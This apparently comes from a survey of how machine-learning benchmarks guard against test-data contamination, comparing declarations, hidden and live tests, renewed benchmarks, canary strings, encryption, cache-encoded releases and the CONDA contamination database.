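*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) requires submitters to provide the code behind their results, a description of the model, and a general statement that, to the best of their knowledge, they used the test data appropriately and did not manipulate the results. Submitters who want a place on the main leaderboard must also request verification. The maintainers then read the code and repeat the evaluation on a random sample of the training-test splits. Unverified results go on a separate leaderboard.

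Repeating a random sample of the submitted results is a good defence against invented ones. If a submitter had falsified 10% of the results and the maintainers repeated 20 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false result would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Repeating everything would take a great deal of computing time, since the original experiments on 51 datasets took about 15 years of it in total.

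Verification does not detect pretraining contamination, however, because a pretrained model retains what it learned when it is run again. The statement applies to all kinds of model and does not mention pretraining data, so a developer could take it to cover only the evaluation. The maintainers reject results if they find that someone misused the test data, but they would need evidence from outside the submission to find misuse in pretraining. Prior Labs did more than the statement explicitly asks for when it compared the training tables of Real-TabPFN-2.5 with TabArena's datasets.

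The next table compares the four sets of rules.

| Leaderboard | What the submitter declares | Result of admitting overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | One yes or no for all tasks, and a model type | A label; scores unchanged |
| fev-bench | A yes or no for each task | Chronos-Bolt's results replace the model's on those tasks |
| MTEB | A list of training datasets | A lower zero-shot percentage; scores unchanged |
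| TabArena | Appropriate use of test data | No fixed adjustment; maintainers reject misuse |

On all four, a false declaration works until somebody finds evidence against it.

### Community flags on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open language models, from 2023 to 2025. Users who suspected that a model had been trained on a test could open a public discussion and present their evidence. If the maintainers were persuaded, they flagged the model, which hid it from the default table.

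A model could be flagged even if its developer was dishonest, but only if someone took an interest in it. A suspiciously high score attracted attention, while a small model that had gained five points from a leak probably did not. Many entries were also merges, made by combining the parameters of existing models, so contamination in one model could inflate the scores of many others whose creators might have known nothing about it.

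### A training corpus without the test data

Maintainers can give developers safe pretraining data instead of asking what data they used. Salesforce released GIFT-Eval with a pretraining collection that excludes the benchmark's test data. The collection contains 88 datasets and 230 billion data points, while the training and test component contains 177 million. Aksu and colleagues retrained Moirai on this collection to measure the effect of leakage.

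If several developers trained only on this collection, their models would also be easier to compare, because differences in scores would come from the models' designs and not their data. But a developer who wants the most accurate model has good reason to add more data, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

Even without additions, the guarantee covers only direct overlap with one benchmark. The collection may include series closely related to a test series and covering the same period. Another benchmark may test on some of the collection's datasets. Shchur and colleagues built fev-bench from public sources, including the Monash archive and GIFT-Eval, so a developer would have to check any training collection against it separately. Real-TabPFN's filters had the same limitation when Baesens and colleagues tested the model on loan data.

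### Hidden test sets

A hidden test makes a declaration unnecessary if only the organisation that runs it ever has access to the questions. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) recommends this for tests on microscope images of tissue, where most benchmarks draw on the same public cancer archive as the training data. It proposes collecting new cases from hospitals whose data is not in any major training set. The maintainers would keep part of the test private, and developers would upload their models to an isolated server so that the images never leave it.

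The audit also recommends limiting how often a developer can submit, because every score reveals a little about the test. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 questions and a developer has 100 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70%. Each measured score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 100 would score about 73.6% by luck alone.

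Limits on submissions slow research. Shchur and colleagues add that a hidden forecasting test gives no breakdown of errors by series, so researchers cannot see where their model fails. They consider hidden tests a useful supplement to fev-bench but a poor tool for developing models.

Developers of commercial language models are unlikely to hand over the parameters, but if the evaluator sends the questions to the company's service instead, the company receives the test. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* describes TRUCE, a system that offers two ways around this. Either the developer trusts the test's owner to run the model, or both sides put their material in a secure computing environment that reveals neither to the other. Both options take effort, which is hardest on small open-source teams.

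### SWE-bench Pro's three parts

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI described this as a temporary choice until new, uncontaminated tests were available. Scale AI had released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 with 1,865 programming problems in three parts:

- 731 public problems, from open-source projects.
- 858 problems that Scale AI keeps private, from other open-source projects.
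- 276 problems from the private code of start-up companies. Scale AI publishes the results but not the problems.

Scale AI chose open-source projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code on the same terms. It hoped these licences would discourage companies from training on the code.

Scale AI can withhold its list of problems for the second part, but the projects are public, and so are their repairs. A model may therefore have trained on a repair even if its developer never had access to the benchmark. Only the start-ups' code is inaccessible to ordinary web crawlers.

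In Scale AI's first results for SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each solved about 23% of the public problems, but only about 15% and 18%, respectively, of the problems from start-ups' private code. Training on public code could explain the drops, but the private code may also be harder to work with, and no model untrained on the public code was available to separate the two explanations. OpenAI later questioned models and found some signs of exposure to SWE-bench Pro, though fewer and weaker than for SWE-bench Verified.

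### Live forecasting tests

A forecasting competition can collect entries before the outcomes exist, when even the organisers do not know the answers, and score them later. In the M6 competition, held in 2022 and 2023, teams forecast every four weeks for about a year how 100 stocks and funds would perform relative to one another. The organisers did not need to know what was in anyone's training data, because none of it could contain the following month's prices.

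Testing models on forecasts of future values is the strongest protection available against leaked test values, both direct and indirect. A model trained on the DAX would gain no unfair advantage in forecasting the S&P 500, because neither index's future values are known when the forecast is made. Readers only have to trust that the organisers recorded the forecasts on time and scored all of them.

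The main drawback of live tests is the delay. Shchur and colleagues note that researchers may have to wait months for the outcomes, which is impractical for someone comparing ten versions of a model in a week. Live tests also cover a limited period. M6 had 12 rounds, and its 100 assets often moved together, so it provided much less independent evidence than 1,200 separate forecasts would. A year of unusual markets can favour a method that does badly the next year.

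### Renewed tests for language models

Language benchmarks can come close to a live test by adding questions regularly. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one first appeared, so evaluators can score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff. However, new contest problems often resemble older ones.

The method requires an accurate cutoff, which some developers do not give. It also stops protecting a problem once a later model has trained on it. Xu and colleagues found no LiveCodeBench problems in their searches of web text, but the training dataset DeepCoder-Preview included a version of the benchmark. A developer who trained a model on that dataset would need to test it on later problems.

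Some maintainers have automated the writing of new questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* describes AntiLeakBench, whose software builds questions from facts that changed after a model's training, and CoreEval, which replaces outdated facts in existing questions with current ones. Both are better suited to testing knowledge of recent events than mathematics or programming, where the answers do not change.

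Renewing a benchmark also makes progress harder to track. If one model scored 60% on last year's questions and another scores 65% on this year's, the difference could come from the questions. To compare the models, maintainers have to run the old one on the new questions, which is impossible if its developer has withdrawn it. But if a benchmark adds new datasets only once, later models can train on them. Shchur and colleagues make this point about TIME, the forecasting benchmark that supplied the clean examples for *TSFMAudit*.

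### Language models on tabular leaderboards

Tabular leaderboards leave out general language models almost entirely, partly because of contamination. Çelik and Purucker argue in *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?* that many public tables have been on the web for years in machine-readable form, so a language model may repeat memorised answers. A fair ranking would need hidden datasets, but researchers who develop tabular models rely on open benchmarks to see where their models fail, and closing the benchmarks would slow that work.

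They give other reasons too. A language model receives a table as text, and its score can change with the format. Running a large language model on hundreds of datasets costs far more than running any other method, and they consider the evidence so far too discouraging to justify the expense, except for tasks with about 64 labelled rows or fewer, where general knowledge about the subject can make up for the lack of data.

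Çelik and Purucker work for Prior Labs, which sells the tabular model TabPFN and benefits if customers believe language models are poor at tabular tasks. Purucker also helped to create TabArena. Tests by Silvestri and colleagues independently support their concern about contamination, although these tests found contamination on some public tables and not on others.

The conflict with open research may also be less severe than they suggest. Maintainers could keep the current public datasets for development and add a smaller hidden set for the final ranking, as the pathology audit recommends. Someone would have to find tables that are not already on the web and pay to run the models on them. Çelik and Purucker expect this to happen anyway, because companies are beginning to offer tabular models only through online services, which outsiders cannot inspect either.

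### Marker strings and encryption

Benchmark creators can also make a test easier to keep out of training data when they publish it. The simplest method is to put a long random code, often called a canary, in every file of the benchmark. Developers can then search for the code and discard any document that contains it. BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, popularised the method.

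A marker can also reveal a leak, because no model could produce a long random code by chance. The personal blog tianpan.co (2026) repeats reports that an unreleased early version of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both reproduced BIG-Bench's code exactly. If so, their developers' filters missed at least one document that contained it. Papers and forum posts about the marker also quote the code, so that document need not have been a test file. Reproducing the code is therefore better evidence of a failed filter than of an inflated score.

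The method fails whenever someone copies a question without the marker. A blogger who quotes one problem has no reason to include it, and a program that paraphrases questions will probably drop it. A marker would have kept the paraphrased GPQA questions out of Soofi S's training data only if the team had first checked the original files for it.

Some maintainers encrypt their benchmarks so that web crawlers collect only unreadable data. GPQA, for example, distributes its questions in a password-protected compressed file and prints the password next to the download link, so a researcher can open the file in seconds. The protection ends as soon as someone posts the decrypted questions. Encryption also does not stop a developer who downloads the benchmark on purpose, and Soofi S's team selected its copy from Hugging Face by an automatic rule.

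### Publishing a test that models cannot train on

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* proposes never publishing benchmark questions as text. The idea depends on how a transformer processes a question. For each token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key K and a value V, which it uses again when processing later tokens. The software stores these lists in a cache to avoid reprocessing the question for every word of the answer.

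For a question of t tokens and a model with L layers, the benchmark's creators would publish

$$\left(\{K^{(l)}_{1:t},\, V^{(l)}_{1:t}\}_{l=1}^{L},\; h_t^{(L-1)},\; Y\right)$$

Here h is the model's internal state for the last token of the question, just before the final layer, and Y is the correct answer in plain text. An evaluator loads the cache and h, runs the final layer to get the first token of the model's answer, and generates the rest as usual. The published file does not contain the question's tokens, which ordinary pretraining needs because the model learns by predicting each token from those before it.

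A cache works only with the model that produced it. The proposal is to encode each benchmark with one or a few widely used "anchor" models and translate the result for other models with a linear transformation. Evaluators could reuse that transformation for every benchmark encoded with the same anchor. A longer-term alternative would describe each text by its similarity to a few hundred shared reference texts, so that the standard would not depend on any single model.

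Support for translation comes from other experiments, in which researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss of accuracy. That is not enough for a leaderboard, because translation could change the ranking if it lowered one model's score by two points and left another's unchanged. The proposal recommends comparing scores on encoded and plain versions of existing benchmarks to check for such differences.

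Storage is a smaller problem. The cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 50 gigabytes with Llama 2 7B. If MMLU's 14,042 questions averaged 100 tokens, the benchmark would need about 700 gigabytes. Keeping 0.7% of the cache would reduce this to about 5 gigabytes, with what the proposal calls a subtle effect on performance. Keeping 12%, which reportedly preserves performance, would take about 84 gigabytes.

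The secrecy of the questions is less certain. Researchers have already recovered text from caches, although their attacks work much less well on the type of attention that many recent models use. A simpler attack may also work, because an evaluator can add any text after the cached question, including a request to repeat it, and a capable anchor model might do so.

The format also seems to allow deliberate training. Because the answers are in plain text, a developer could load the cache, hold it fixed and train the model to produce Y. The proposal would therefore protect mainly against accidental contamination by web crawlers, which would still be useful because much of the contamination in this field appears to be accidental.

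The method does not suit models that are not transformers, or tests in which the input changes as the model acts, such as long conversations and many agent tasks. It also stops people from reading the questions, so outsiders could not inspect an encoded benchmark's problems the way OpenAI's engineers did when they found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

### The CONDA contamination database

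Evidence of contamination is scattered across papers, model reports and online discussions. In 2024, the organisers of CONDA, a workshop on data contamination, set up a public database to collect it. Contributors use GitHub to submit entries that list a benchmark, the corpus or model in which they found it, and the evidence. The organisers' first report covered 566 entries about 91 contaminated sources, submitted by 23 contributors.

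A researcher choosing a benchmark can look it up in the database before running any tests, and a maintainer can check a submitter's declaration against the entries. The evidence varies in strength because some entries come from searches of training text and others from a model's output. A benchmark with no entry may be clean or may never have been checked. Because the database has so few contributors, a missing entry for a less popular benchmark or a new model quite likely means that nobody has checked.

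### Who has to be trusted

The table compares the measures by what a reader has to believe before accepting a score as free of contamination.

| Measure | What others have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Declared overlap | The developer's honesty and knowledge of its own data | Honest developers can lose places to silent ones |
| Separate training corpus | That the developer used nothing else and the maintainers found every copy | Less training data |
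| Hidden test | The organisation that holds the test, and any company that receives the questions | Slow feedback; outsiders cannot check the questions |
| Live forecasting test | The organisers' record of when forecasts arrived | Months of waiting |
| Renewed test | The model's stated training cutoff | Constant work; scores from different dates are hard to compare |
| Marker string | That copies keep the string and developers filter for it | Almost none |
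| Encryption | That nobody posts the decrypted text | A little inconvenience |
| Contamination-resistant release | That nobody recovers the questions and translation is accurate | Storage; unreadable questions |
| Contamination database | The contributors' evidence | Volunteers' time |

Only the live test would work against a developer who tried to cheat and had access to everything already published. A hidden test is almost as effective if the model runs on the evaluator's computers, but the strongest language models rarely do, so the company that wants the high score usually receives the questions.
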